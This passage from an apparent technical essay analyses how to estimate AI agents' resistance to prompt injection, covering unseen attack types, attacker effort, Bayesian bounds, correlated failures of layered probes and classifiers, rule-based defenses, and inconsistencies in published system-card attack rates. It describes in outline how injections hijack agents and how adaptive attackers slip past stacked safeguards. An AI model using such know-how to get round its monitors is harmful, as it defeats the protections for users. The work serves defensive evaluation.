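He and colleagues suspect that attackers such as RL-Hammer and PISmith kept rewording a few strategies. They had a language model describe how each successful injection worked, and used software to reduce the descriptions to a set of recurring strategies. They then scored, from 0 to 1, how fully those strategies explained comparison attacks from a separate source. RL-Hammer's score leveled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B, and PISmith's stopped improving after the first two of nine checkpoints. When they rewarded an attacker for using strategies missing from its collection, the score reached about 0.60. The comparison attacks all came from one family, so 0.60 doesn't mean that the collection covers 60% of the attacks an agent might face.

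Both attackers already had features meant to encourage variety, but these features measured differences in the text. RL-Hammer's developers reported that their attacker could satisfy such a measure by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) recommends tracking the distribution of attacks alongside their success rate. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker designed with variety as an explicit goal, even among attacks with the same objective in the same environment.

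### How the grouping changes the answer

The Good-Turing estimate depends on what counts as a type. This invented table groups the same 500 successes in three ways.

| Attacks count as the same type if they share | Types seen once | Chance that the next success is new |
|---|---|---|
| Their exact wording | 450 | 90% |
| Their strategy | 12 | 2.4% |
| A broad family of strategies | 1 | 0.2% |

*Agent Against Agent* (2026) gives real counts for an automated attacker that sorts its working examples by strategy. The attacker found seven strategies. Two of them account for 79 examples, about 80% of the total, and two others have one example each, so the Good-Turing estimate is about 2%. The estimate would fall to zero if a reviewer decided that both single examples were variants of larger groups. The library isn't a random sample of successful attacks, so the 2% only illustrates how sensitive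 the estimate is to how the examples are grouped.

Researchers group attacks differently. The organizers of the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena sorted participants' attacks into 27 strategies. *SoK* (2026), a survey that breaks prompt injections into components, places nearly all 27 in one component, the construction of the injected text. *AutoPI* (2026) measures coverage against a fixed catalogue of techniques instead of deriving types from the attacks. A fixed catalogue makes two tests easier to compare, but a test that covers every entry can still miss a technique the catalogue leaves out.

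Two attacks should count as the same type in estimates of the residual probability if fixing one also stops the other. A developer can check this by training the agent on some attacks from a group and testing it on the rest. But one example may not be enough for a reliable fix. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the Good-Turing idea to estimate the total probability of situations that a machine-learning system has encountered fewer than a chosen number of times. With a threshold of five, the estimate would cover attack types with four or fewer examples, including those with none.

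### Attacker effort in place of time

Reliability engineers often describe a machine by its average time to failure. Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993), in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, asked whether a similar measure could work for security. They treated a security breach as the equivalent of a failure, but found no good equivalent for time. A system can run for years without a breach because nobody attacks it. An attacker can also prepare on a different system, or bribe an employee in a moment.

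Littlewood and colleagues therefore proposed measuring the attacker's *effort*, which could include money, working time and skill. An effort-to-breach distribution would describe a system's security by giving the chance that it withstands an attack of any given effort. Predicting breaches per year also requires an estimate of how much effort attackers will spend in a year. They preferred to keep the two estimates separate, because the first describes the system and the second describes its surroundings. They called their proposal tentative and suggested starting with systems that have modest security requirements, since only those would produce enough breaches to study.

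*Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1993) describes a pilot experiment to collect data from real intrusions. *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior* (Jonsson and Olovsson, 1997) reports intrusion experiments with undergraduate students as attackers and divides the process into three phases. The students first learned about the system, then used standard attacks, and finally had to invent new ones. During the standard-attack phase, the effort between breaches appeared to follow an exponential distribution, which means the chance of a breach in the next hour of work doesn't depend on how many hours have passed since the last one.

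With an exponential distribution and a mean effort of θ, the chance of withstanding an effort e is

exp(−e/θ).

If attackers in the standard phase make 20 breaches in 400 hours of work, the mean time between breaches, θ, is 20 hours. The system then has a 61% chance of withstanding 10 hours of attack and a 0.7% chance of withstanding 100 hours. But a test that ends during the learning phase will make the system look too secure, and we can't use data from the standard phase to predict how long an attacker will need to invent a new attack.

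### What effort means for an automated attacker

The simplest unit is the number of attempts. In the Arena competition, people needed about 200 attempts per success against Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 against Gemini 2.5 Pro. In an automated search, the attacker also pays for each run of the agent, for a model that rewrites the injection and often for another that scores the result. If this costs ten cents per attempt, 250 attempts cost $25.

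A defense by He and colleagues trained agents to check whether each action served the user's task. Fixed attacks then succeeded in under 0.5% of AgentDojo cases on average. But attackers who revised their injections over about 250 attempts per task succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 tasks chosen for their vulnerability.

An abandoned search still provides information, because it shows that breaking the scenario would take more attempts than were made. Suppose a search succeeds in 4 of 40 scenarios, after 100 attempts on average, and is abandoned in the other 36 after 250 attempts each, for a total of 9,400 attempts. If every attempt has the same chance of success, a success takes 2,350 attempts on average, and only about 35% of scenarios would withstand 2,500. If the other 36 scenarios can't be broken at all, 90% would withstand any number of attempts. The searches by Nasr and colleagues usually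 stalled long before their budget ran out, which suggests that the chance of success is often not constant.

Counting attempts also leaves out most of the work that an attacker can do in advance. PISmith and RL-Hammer need long training, but can then write injections for many tasks cheaply. An injection that cost $25 to find costs a quarter of a cent per agent if 10,000 agents read it. A stronger attacker model can also write more effective injections. A claim that an agent withstands 250 attempts should therefore include the attacker's model, how much practice it had, and the date of the test.

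### Why testing can't establish one failure in a billion hours

Some safety-critical computer systems must fail less than once in a billion hours. This requirement prompted Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, as they recall in a 2011 article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. In the 1993 paper, they considered evidence from testing, models of a system's structure, its improvement as engineers fix bugs, and good engineering practice. Together, these support a stronger claim than any one of them alone, but they concluded that it still falls well short of the requirement.

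Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, calculated how long the testing would take. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, one copy would run for about 10 billion hours, or 1.1 million years, on average before it failed. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait for the first failure would be 114 years.

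They also considered whether engineers could reach the target by finding and fixing bugs, then extrapolating the improvement. In one experiment, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% for the first version of a program to 0.08% for the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach one failure in a billion hours after 17 fixes, assuming one input per minute. Finding the last of those bugs would take about 22 billion test inputs, or 42 years at 1,000 times normal speed. For five similar programs, it would take between 19 and 66 years.

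Time is less of an obstacle for AI agents, because a large company can run many thousands of copies at once, but cost is still an obstacle. Suppose a product has 50 million sessions a day and its developer wants to show that it will average less than one hijacking a year. That is a rate of about 1 in 18 billion sessions, and showing it would take about 55 billion test sessions without a hijacking. At ten cents a session, the tests would cost $5.5 billion. Even then, the result would apply only if the test sessions matched real ones, including the attacks in them.

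Another possibility is to build a system from several safeguards and multiply their failure rates, but this depends on whether the safeguards fail independently.

### The worst prior consistent with a partial belief

Bayesian analysis can combine a test with other evidence, such as an agent's design or the record of earlier versions, but choosing the prior distribution is difficult. With a uniform prior, if k attempts to hijack the agent have all failed, the chance that the next m will also all fail is (k + 1)/(k + m + 1). After 1,000 failed attempts, the chance that the next 1,000 will all fail is therefore only about 50%. A more favorable prior gives a higher figure, but the assessor has to justify that prior.

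*Conservative Bayesian inference* requires the assessor to state only part of a prior. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018), which uses the method for catastrophic failures of robots, gives the example of being 90% confident that a failure probability is below 0.001. Infinitely many priors fit such a statement, and the method finds the one that is worst for the claim the assessor wants to make.

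Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that an agent's hijacking rate is at most 1 in 10,000, and has no other belief about it. The agent then withstands 1,000 independent attempts. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, give a general solution for the chance that it will also withstand the next batch. For a batch of 1,000, the solution works as follows:

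1. The worst place for the 90% is the highest rate allowed, 0.01%. An agent with that rate has a 90.5% chance of withstanding 1,000 attempts.
2. The other 10% goes to some higher rate, x. If x is very high, the clean test almost rules it out. If x is barely above 0.01%, it adds little future risk. The worst value lies in between.
3. By Bayes's rule, the chance that the agent withstands the next 1,000 attempts is

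[0.9 × 0.9999^2,000 + 0.1 × (1 − x)^2,000] / [0.9 × 0.9999^1,000 + 0.1 × (1 − x)^1,000].

4. This is lowest when x is about 0.082%, where it equals 88.1%.

Every prior consistent with the assessor's belief therefore gives at least an 88.1% chance. Before the test, the minimum was 81.4%, because the worst prior could assign the assessor's 10% doubt to an agent that every attack hijacks.

The worst prior is different for each claim.

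| Claim | Lowest probability before the test | Lowest probability after 1,000 failed attempts | Worst rate for the doubtful 10%, after the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The next 1,000 attempts all fail | 81.4% | 88.1% | 0.082% |
| The hijacking rate is at most 0.01% | 90% | 90% | Just above 0.01% |
| The hijacking rate is at most 0.1% | 90% | 95.7% | Just above 0.1% |
| The hijacking rate is at most 0.3% | 90% | 99.4% | Just above 0.3% |

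The test adds nothing to the assessor's confidence in the 0.01% bound, because an agent with a rate just above 0.01% would be almost as likely to pass as one with a rate of 0.01%. It adds more to the assessor's confidence in the higher bounds.

Salako and Muhammad stress that a prior is conservative only for a particular claim. The prior in the first row puts all its probability on rates of 0.01% and 0.082%. An assessor who reused it for the third claim would be 100% confident that the rate is at most 0.1%, when the correct worst-case confidence is 95.7%. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of autonomous vehicles, warns that this mistake always makes the result too optimistic.

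For very small rates, the conclusion depends almost entirely on the initial belief. Suppose the assessor is 90% confident that hijacking is impossible, perhaps because of a restriction in the agent's design. After 1,000 failed attempts, the probability that the next million will also fail is at least 90.1%. It is lowest when the assessor's other 10% is assigned to a hijacking rate of about 7 in a million, because 1,000 attempts would almost never include a success at that rate but a million almost certainly would.

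An assessor also needs evidence for the 90% confidence. Nasr and colleagues broke most of the published defenses they tested, so an assessor might have only 20% confidence that a new defense keeps the rate at or below 0.01% against determined attackers. The lowest probability of withstanding the next 1,000 attempts would then be 56% instead of 88.1%.

All these figures treat the attempts as independent. Salako and Muhammad note that even small departures from independence can significantly affect the results. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) applies the method when one test's outcome may affect the next, so the assessor must consider priors over the dependence as well as the failure rate.

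### Attackers respond to defenses

Critics can object that these methods are unsuited to security because they assume the future will resemble the past. Unlike wear on a bearing, an attacker may switch to a new method when the old one stops working. An attacker can also seek out rare flaws. If one in a billion ordinary inputs triggers a fault, users will hardly ever encounter it, but an attacker who discovers it can trigger it every time.

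In the earlier Good-Turing example, the estimated residual probability after the developer blocks every recorded type is 0.012% per attempt, provided that attackers keep using the same mix of attacks. Suppose that the unrecorded types that work make up 0.1% of attempts, which means that 12% of the attempts using them succeed. If attackers notice that everything else now fails and switch to those types, the hijacking rate will rise from 0.012% to 12%, even though the agent hasn't changed.

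One response is to give recent tests more weight. Suppose a company makes 1,000 attempts every month without a hijacking, and halves the weight of each result every three months. The total weight never exceeds about 4,850 attempts, however long the record becomes. The approximate 95% upper bound on the hijacking rate therefore can't fall below 0.06%, whereas five years of unweighted results would give 0.005%. The higher figure is more realistic if attacks change that quickly, but weighting only helps once new attacks have appeared in the tests, because untried methods don't affect the result.

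A company can also put an expiry date on its claim. If researchers have found a new type of working attack every 60 days on average, and discoveries occur randomly at a constant rate, there is a 61% chance that none will appear in the next 30 days. For a 95% chance, the claim would have to expire after three days. A company could reasonably choose a longer period for an agent that can only summarize public web pages than for one that makes payments. The calculation relies on the past rate of discovery, which a better attacker model could quickly make obsolete.

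Retesting after each change addresses the part of the problem that the developer controls. *Raise or Check?* (2026) studies how much additional fuzzing software needs after its developers change it. Using data from 15 projects with 968 reported vulnerabilities, it simulated five ways of allocating a limited amount of fuzzing to the days when changes looked risky. The most efficient way took about 92 fuzzing sessions per vulnerability found. An agent's developer could similarly reserve the largest tests for a new model or tool and run smaller ones after minor edits to the agent's instructions.

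Each retest needs both old and new attacks. Replaying the recorded ones shows whether a change has reopened a known weakness. New ones are needed because an agent that has learned to resist thousands of recorded injections may still follow one that uses a different strategy. Attackers can also improve while the agent stays the same, so the release of a stronger model that they could use is as good a reason to retest as a change to the agent.

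## Whether the failure rates of separate safeguards can be multiplied

Developers often place several safeguards around an agent. One layer might scan the content the agent reads, and another might check each action before it takes effect. If each layer misses 5% of attacks, a common calculation gives the share that both miss:

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%.

Four such layers would together miss only about 6 attacks in a million. To get this estimate, the developer would only need to measure miss rates of a few percent, which takes a few hundred attempts per layer.

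The exact rule is

Pr(both miss) = Pr(first misses) × Pr(second misses, given that the first missed).

Multiplying the layers' separate failure rates uses the second layer's miss rate over all attacks in place of its miss rate on attacks that got past the first. This is correct only if the layers fail independently, so that an attack that gets past the first layer is no more likely than any other to get past the second.

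Suppose instead that a tenth of attacks are hard to detect, and that each layer misses half of the hard ones and none of the others. Each layer still misses 5% of attacks, but two layers together miss 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 2.5%, which is ten times the 0.25% obtained by multiplying their miss rates. A third layer of the same kind reduces this only to 1.25%, while multiplying gives 0.0125%. An attacker who learns what makes attacks hard to detect and uses only those gets past two layers 25% of the time.

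*CivicShield* (2026), a proposed design for protecting government chatbots, multiplies its layers' miss rates together. It also warns that three of the layers rely on the meaning of text, so an attack that evades one may also evade the others.

### Why independently written programs fail together

Software engineers met this problem in the 1980s, when they hoped to make critical systems safer by having several teams write the same program and taking a majority vote. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, let θ(x) stand for the share of all programmers whose program would fail on input x. If two programs are chosen at random, the chance that both fail on a random input is the average of θ², which equals

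(average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term is the multiplied figure. The variance can't be negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard, so multiplication gives too low a result whenever some inputs are harder than others. In the example with hard attacks, the average is 0.05, so the first term is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. Adding the variance of 0.0225 gives 0.025, or 2.5%.

Variation in difficulty across inputs matters even when programs rarely fail. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, a program fails on only 0.02% of inputs on average. If failures were independent, a majority vote among 5 programs would fail less than once in a billion inputs. With the variation in difficulty they assumed, it would take 17 programs to achieve that failure rate.

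Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system. Each program had to pass 200 acceptance tests, and the researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 126 or so expected if failures were independent. Eight programs failed together on two of those inputs.

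Some of these failures came from shared misconceptions. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer rounds its results. Programs from the two universities also failed together, so attending the same university doesn't explain the overlap. Knight and Leveson caution that their result may not extend to other applications.

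Unlike these programs, an agent's safeguards need not do the same job in the same way. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extends Eckhardt and Lee's model to programs developed by deliberately different methods, and shows that using different methods lowers the chance of simultaneous failure. For two layers with different weaknesses, a covariance replaces the variance, and it can be negative. Multiplying the failure rates may then overstate the risk, for example if one layer misses only attacks in unusual languages and the other misses only attacks hidden in images.

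### How much language-model safeguards overlap

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured the overlap between safeguards that review an agent's actions. The test used 560 harmful actions, a set of 174 text-matching rules and four language models acting as judges.

| Pair of layers | Miss rates alone | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
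| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

A judge from another company overlapped with the others about as much as judges from the same company did. Pairing a judge with the rules worked better, but Yang concludes only that the test detected no correlation between the two, not that they are independent. The 1.3% is 7 actions out of 560, which is consistent with a true rate of up to 2.3%. On a set of risky commands collected by another team, the rules and the judges overlapped substantially. None of these tests included an attacker who adapted to the safeguards.

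Yang also found that improving one layer may not improve the system. Extra rules for cloud computing reduced the rule layer's misses by 20%, but the judges were already catching every additional harmful action that these rules caught.

Even a weak correlation matters when the miss rates are small. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact formula for two layers with miss rates p₁ and p₂:

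Pr(both miss) = p₁p₂ + φ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)),

where φ is the correlation between their misses. The table applies it to two equally good layers.

| Miss rate of each layer | Both miss, φ = 0 | Both miss, φ = 0.01 | Both miss, φ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.25% | 0.30% | 0.73% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.11% |
| 0.1% | 1 in a million | 11 in a million | 101 in a million |

A correlation of 0.01 between two layers' misses is too weak to notice in most tests. Compared with independent layers, it barely changes the combined miss rate if each layer misses 5% of injections, but makes it eleven times as high if each misses 0.1%.

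Alotaibi and Ahmed also compared estimates from separate layers with attacks on a complete system. They tested jailbreaks rather than injected instructions, on an older chat model, Vicuna-7B. Attacks on the unprotected model succeeded for 74% of harmful requests. With each of six safeguards added alone, the rate was between 65% and 75%. Multiplying those six rates gives 14%, but with all six safeguards together, attacks succeeded 57% of the time. Much of the error arises because the model resisted about a quarter of the requests without any safeguard, and multiplying the rates counts that resistance six times.

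A more careful estimate was 47%, the share of requests for which the separate attacks on all six layers had succeeded. That was still too low, perhaps partly because it required six searches to succeed, while the attacker of the complete system needed only one to succeed. Layers also interact. With a seventh safeguard added, the complete system refused 83 of 100 harmless requests, including 23 that no layer had refused on its own.

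### The claim of independence for Claude Opus 5

In the system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic describes auto mode in its browser products as having two layers. Probes inspect incoming tool results for injected instructions, and a classifier blocks dangerous outgoing actions. Anthropic states that the layers "fail independently" because they act at different points, and that an attack has to defeat both.

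Acting at different points doesn't make the two layers' failures statistically independent. An attack would have to defeat both layers even if they always missed the same attacks. For example, if an injected payment request closely resembles the user's own task, the probes may miss the text and the classifier may miss the payment.

Anthropic tested the combination in 129 browser scenarios with 10 attempts each. The table shows the results for models that reasoned before acting, with approximate counts calculated from the published percentages.

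| Model | Successes in 1,290 attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios broken, no safeguards | Successes with both layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | about 48 (3.70%) | 11 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | about 12 (0.93%) | 9 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | about 383 (29.7%) | 71 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | about 406 (31.5%) | 81 | 1 |

The two layers together stopped almost all of these attacks. The results for Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 are stronger evidence of this than the result of zero for Opus 5, because many more attacks on those two models would have succeeded without the safeguards. The calculation used for the auto mode evaluation of coding agents gives a 95% upper bound on the attack success rate for Opus 5 with both layers. The bound is 0.23% if all 1,290 attempts were independent and 2.3% if repeated attempts in a scenario add no information.

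The counts don't show whether the layers fail independently, because Anthropic published no browser results with only one layer switched on. The last column could look the same if the probes stopped every attack and the classifier contributed nothing, or if each layer independently missed 5% of attacks. In the second case, about one of the 383 attacks that worked on Mythos 5 would be expected to get past both layers, and there would be a 38% chance that none did.

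The coding tests described earlier, with 8,000 attempts per model in 40 scenarios, do include runs with the probes alone.

| Model | Successes without and with probes | Scenarios broken without and with probes | Share of successes remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 562 and 167 | 23 and 15 | 30% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 45 and 14 | 13 and 4 | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25 and 7 | 7 and 5 | 28% |
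| Claude Mythos 5 | 36 and 33 | 8 and 11 | 92% |

These figures concern a different pair of layers, the model's own resistance and the probes. If the probes missed attacks independently of whether the model resisted them, about the same share of successful attacks should get past the probes for every model. Three of the four models fit that pattern, but Mythos 5 does not. The attacks that work on Mythos 5 may be ones the probes tend to miss, or the probes may work less well with that model. Chance could also explain part of the difference if most of the successful attacks came from a few scenarios.

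The fall from 13 broken scenarios to 4 for Opus 5 is hard to interpret for a similar reason. The probes may have stopped every attack in some scenarios and few in others. Or most of the 13 scenarios may have had only one or two successful attacks, so removing two-thirds of all successes at random would leave many scenarios with none. Counts of successful attacks in each scenario would help distinguish these explanations.

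A probe's miss rate in one setting also can't be used for another. When the same four models operated a computer through its screen, 47% to 72% of the attack successes remained after Anthropic added the probes.

### Measuring the overlap

To test independence, a developer can have the probes and the classifier each record a verdict on the same attacks without blocking anything. Only attacks that the agent follows should count, because the others would have failed anyway. Suppose the agent follows 400 attacks, of which the probes miss 40 and the classifier misses 40. If the two layers were independent, about 4 attacks would get past both. If 20 do, the layers tend to miss the same attacks, and multiplying their miss rates understates the combined miss rate by a factor of five.

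The developer should then run the same attacks with no layers, with each layer alone and with both. These runs can reveal interactions that recorded verdicts don't show, such as a warning from the probes that makes the agent more careful. The developer should also test the complete system against attackers who adapt to it. Alotaibi and Ahmed cite work in which attackers broke through a series of safeguards one stage at a time. Such an attacker can combine a disguise that works on the first layer with one that works on the second, even if ordinary attacks rarely contain both.

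For very low rates, measuring the second layer on attacks that get past the first removes most of the savings that made multiplication attractive. Suppose each layer misses 1 attack in 1,000 and the developer wants to claim a combined rate of about one in a million. The second layer must then catch all but about 1 in 1,000 of the attacks that get past the first. To show this with 95% confidence, the developer needs about 3,000 such attacks, and the second layer must catch them all. Finding that many takes about 3 million attacks drawn at random. Running a classifier on stored text takes much less compute than running an agent, but the developer still needs millions of sufficiently different attacks.

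### Safeguards that restrict actions by rule

Some safeguards limit what the agent can do, whatever it has read, rather than trying to recognize attacks. Suppose ordinary software checks every payment and allows only payments to accounts that the user has saved. If the check works correctly, an injected instruction can't send money to a stranger's account, however many times an attacker tries. For that harm, the developer no longer needs to estimate how often the model is fooled, but must establish that every payment goes through the check, that an attacker can't change the list of saved accounts, and that the rule covers the harms that matter.

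*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) compares several such systems. CaMeL labels each piece of data with its source and permitted recipients, and a program checks the labels before each tool call. In its developers' tests on AgentDojo, no injection within the system's stated scope succeeded, and the agent completed 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Progent checks the name and arguments of each tool call against a list of permissions. It can be added to an existing agent without changing how the agent works, and its developers reported that it reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%.

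Narisetty and colleagues, who work for a security company that sells tools of this kind, tested Progent again in June 2026 with the small open model Qwen2.5-7B. They used eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo suites and ran the test three times. Progent uses a language model to update its permissions. The adapted attack was a fixed text, written with knowledge of Progent, that was meant to persuade this model to allow the harmful action.

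| Suite | No defense | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Team chat | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office work | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The drop from 25.8% to 4.2% is large, but the adapted attack was a weak test because it didn't change in response to failures. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that its milder wording also made the agent less likely to follow it, which would explain why it did worse than the standard attack on average. The office suite provides no evidence about Progent because no attack succeeded there even without a defense.

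Progent also reduced the share of user tasks completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%, and each task took about 15 times as many calls to a language model. Some attacks may therefore have failed because the agent was getting less done, not because a rule blocked a forbidden action.

The success rate didn't fall to zero partly because a language model writes Progent's rules for each task and can loosen them after reading tool results. Ordinary software enforces the rules, but someone still has to estimate the chance that the model makes a mistake or that an attacker misleads it. A rule that a person writes once and the agent can't change avoids this problem, but it may block legitimate tasks that nobody anticipated.

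### Harms that the rules don't cover

A rule can't stop an attack that uses only permitted actions. In *SIEVE*, Liang, Hu and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to pay a bill. The document with the bill contains the correct account and an injected request to pay a "service fee" to another account. Both payments use the same tool, and both account numbers come from the same document, so a rule about tools or sources can't block one payment without blocking the other. SIEVE therefore uses a language model for cases that its rules can't settle. The model can approve the action, block it or ask the user. Attacks still succeeded in 0.34% of cases on AgentDojo and 5.94% on AgentLure, a benchmark that disguises attacks as evidence relevant to the task.

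How much a rule covers depends on how precisely it describes the harm. In the earlier refund case, a rule that lets the agent issue refunds would allow the inflated payment of $1,074.99, but a rule that limits each refund to the amount authorized in the order record would block it. Yang found that the text-matching rules missed about 6% of harmful actions in the two collections their developers had worked with, but 52.9% in a collection about cloud systems, which the rules weren't designed for.

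Narisetty and colleagues describe other gaps. Rules about actions don't prevent an injection from distorting a summary that the user then relies on, and CaMeL's developers explicitly exclude this harm from what the system aims to prevent. Information can also leak indirectly. An attacker may infer a secret from whether a program stops with an error, as CaMeL's developers demonstrated in their own system. Labels can be wrong too, as when a user pastes a stranger's text into a request and the software treats all of it as the user's own.

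When a task requires the agent to act on a stranger's message, such as adding a meeting from an email to a calendar, some systems ask the user to approve the action. The user then becomes another safeguard, whose miss rate will probably rise as approval requests become routine. The user may also miss the same attacks as the other layers, because a payment request that looks normal to a classifier may look normal to a tired user.

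## What published attack success rates leave out

These success rates for attacks on Claude Opus 5 come from Anthropic's system cards for Opus 5 (July 2026) and a later model, Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026). Opus 5 reasoned before acting in every test.

| Test of Claude Opus 5 | Card | Share of attempts | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark, 28 scenarios | July | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 attempts |
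| Gray Swan benchmark, 37 scenarios | September | 0.4% | 4.8% within 15 attempts |
| Coding, older attacker | July | 0.56% | 13 of 40 within 200 attempts |
| Coding, older attacker | September | 2.68% | 27 of 40 within 200 attempts |
| Coding, stronger attacker | September | 90.93% | 40 of 40 within 200 attempts |
| Computer use | July | 0.54% | 1 of 14 within 200 attempts |
| Browser, no safeguards | July | 3.70% | 11 of 129 within 10 attempts |
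| Browser, auto mode | July | 0% | 0 of 129 within 10 attempts |

The rates range from 0% to 91%. All of them can be correct because the tests used different attacks and allowed different numbers of attempts, and because another model answered many of the requests in some of the September tests.

### Attacks chosen because they transfer

Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark reuses attacks from competitions in which people tried to hijack leading models. The July version contains 1,130 distinct attacks that had transferred well between models. These are stronger than typical attacks, so the benchmark probably overstates how often an average attempt succeeds. It also leaves out attacks that work on only one model, which are the ones a determined attacker would look for.

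Selection also makes models that were targets in the competition look worse than others. Suppose two models are equally easy to hijack, and competitors write 100 attacks that work on the first, 30 of which also work on the second. The attack success rate on this set is 100% for the first model and 30% for the second. The second model would have the higher rate if competitors had targeted it instead. For this reason, Anthropic marked the July result for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro as not directly comparable. In September, Anthropic reported only models that had not been targets. That makes the comparison fairer, but every rate comes from attacks that people wrote for other models.

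This benchmark uses a fixed set of attacks, about 40 per scenario in the July version, so "15 attempts" means 15 of those attacks, not an attacker learning from each try. The browser test has a similar limit. According to the September card, its attacks were developed against Claude Opus 4.7 and then applied to newer models, although Anthropic had called the test adaptive in July.

The two coding attackers show how much a measured success rate can depend on the attacker. In the September test, 2.68% of attempts on Opus 5 succeeded with the older attacker, which Gray Swan had trained against earlier Claude models. Gray Swan then trained a stronger attacker for longer, on a more diverse set of attacks, and 90.93% of its attempts on Opus 5 succeeded. Fable 5.1 had a higher rate than Opus 5 against the older attacker (9.26%) but a lower rate against the stronger one (56.87%), so the ranking of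 the two models reversed.

Anthropic regards the stronger attacker as a stress test because it practiced on the same 40 scenarios in which it was then tested, which few real attackers could do. Anthropic still plans to use it as its main coding benchmark. The attacker's success rate against Opus 5 was more than 100 times the July figure of 0.56%, so the July figure should not be read as a property of the model.

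Adding scenarios changes the result as well. Between July and September, the IPI benchmark grew by nine scenarios and about 670 attacks, and the 15-attempt rate for Opus 5 rose from 2.0% to 4.8%. If the original 28 scenarios still averaged 2.0%, the nine new ones must average about 13.5%. The test setup also changed, so the published figures aren't enough to determine how much of the rise came from the new scenarios.

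### What the percentage is a percentage of

Anthropic's November 2025 figure of 1.4% for Opus 4.5 with browser safeguards is the share of attack attempts that succeeded, with 100 attempts allowed per environment. Anthropic counted only attacks that the model encountered, which is sensible because runs in which the agent never reached the injection would otherwise lower the rate.

The attack success rate in Anthropic's chart doesn't show how many environments were broken. Each bar represents roughly 2,200 to 3,200 attempts. If the bar for Opus 4.5 represents 3,000, there were 30 environments with 100 attempts each, and about 42 attempts succeeded. Those successes could all have occurred in one environment or been spread over all 30, so the share of environments broken could be anything from 3% to 100%.

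OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) instead reports the *defender success rate*, the share of queries on which the model resists the attack. On indirect injections, it rose from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79% for Astra. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives Sol's result as an attack success rate of 3.77% and notes that this rate isn't the probability of a breach in actual use.

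### Why 97.13% can't be compared with a 15-attempt rate

A third model, GPT-6 Sol, scored 97.13% on indirect injections, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), which took the figure from a blog's analysis of OpenAI's system card. The remaining 2.87% is close to the 2.0% for Opus 5, but this doesn't show that the two models are about equally robust, because 2.87% is an average over single attempts and 2.0% is the chance of at least one success in 15.

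The 97.13% can't be converted without more data. Suppose the attacks always succeed in 2.87% of scenarios and never in the others. The 15-attempt rate is then also 2.87%. If every scenario instead has the same 2.87% chance on each independent attempt, the 15-attempt rate is

1 − 0.9713^15 = 35%.

Both cases give a score of 97.13%, and only counts for each scenario could show which is closer to the truth.

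Even a perfect conversion between per-attempt and 15-attempt rates wouldn't account for differences in the attacks used. Astra took both kinds of test. Its score of 99.79% on the per-attempt test means that 0.21% of attempts succeeded, so its 15-attempt rate on the same attacks would be between 0.21% and 3.1%, depending on how clustered the successes were. Its 15-attempt rate on the IPI benchmark was 8.5%, which is too high for clustering to explain. The IPI attacks must have been harder for Astra to resist, or the tested systems must have differed in some other way.

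From GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra, the attack success rate fell by a factor of 18 on OpenAI's internal injection test but only by a factor of about three on the IPI benchmark, from 27.0% to 8.5%. Training is one likely reason for the difference, because OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red, its automated attacker, and also uses GPT-Red evaluations for the internal test. For its fixed jailbreak tests, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker that it had kept out of training, but it doesn't describe a similar split for the injection test.

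The two tests even rank OpenAI's models in opposite orders.

| Model | OpenAI's internal test, one attempt | Gray Swan IPI, 15 attempts (July) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94% | 43.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.32% | 30.4% |
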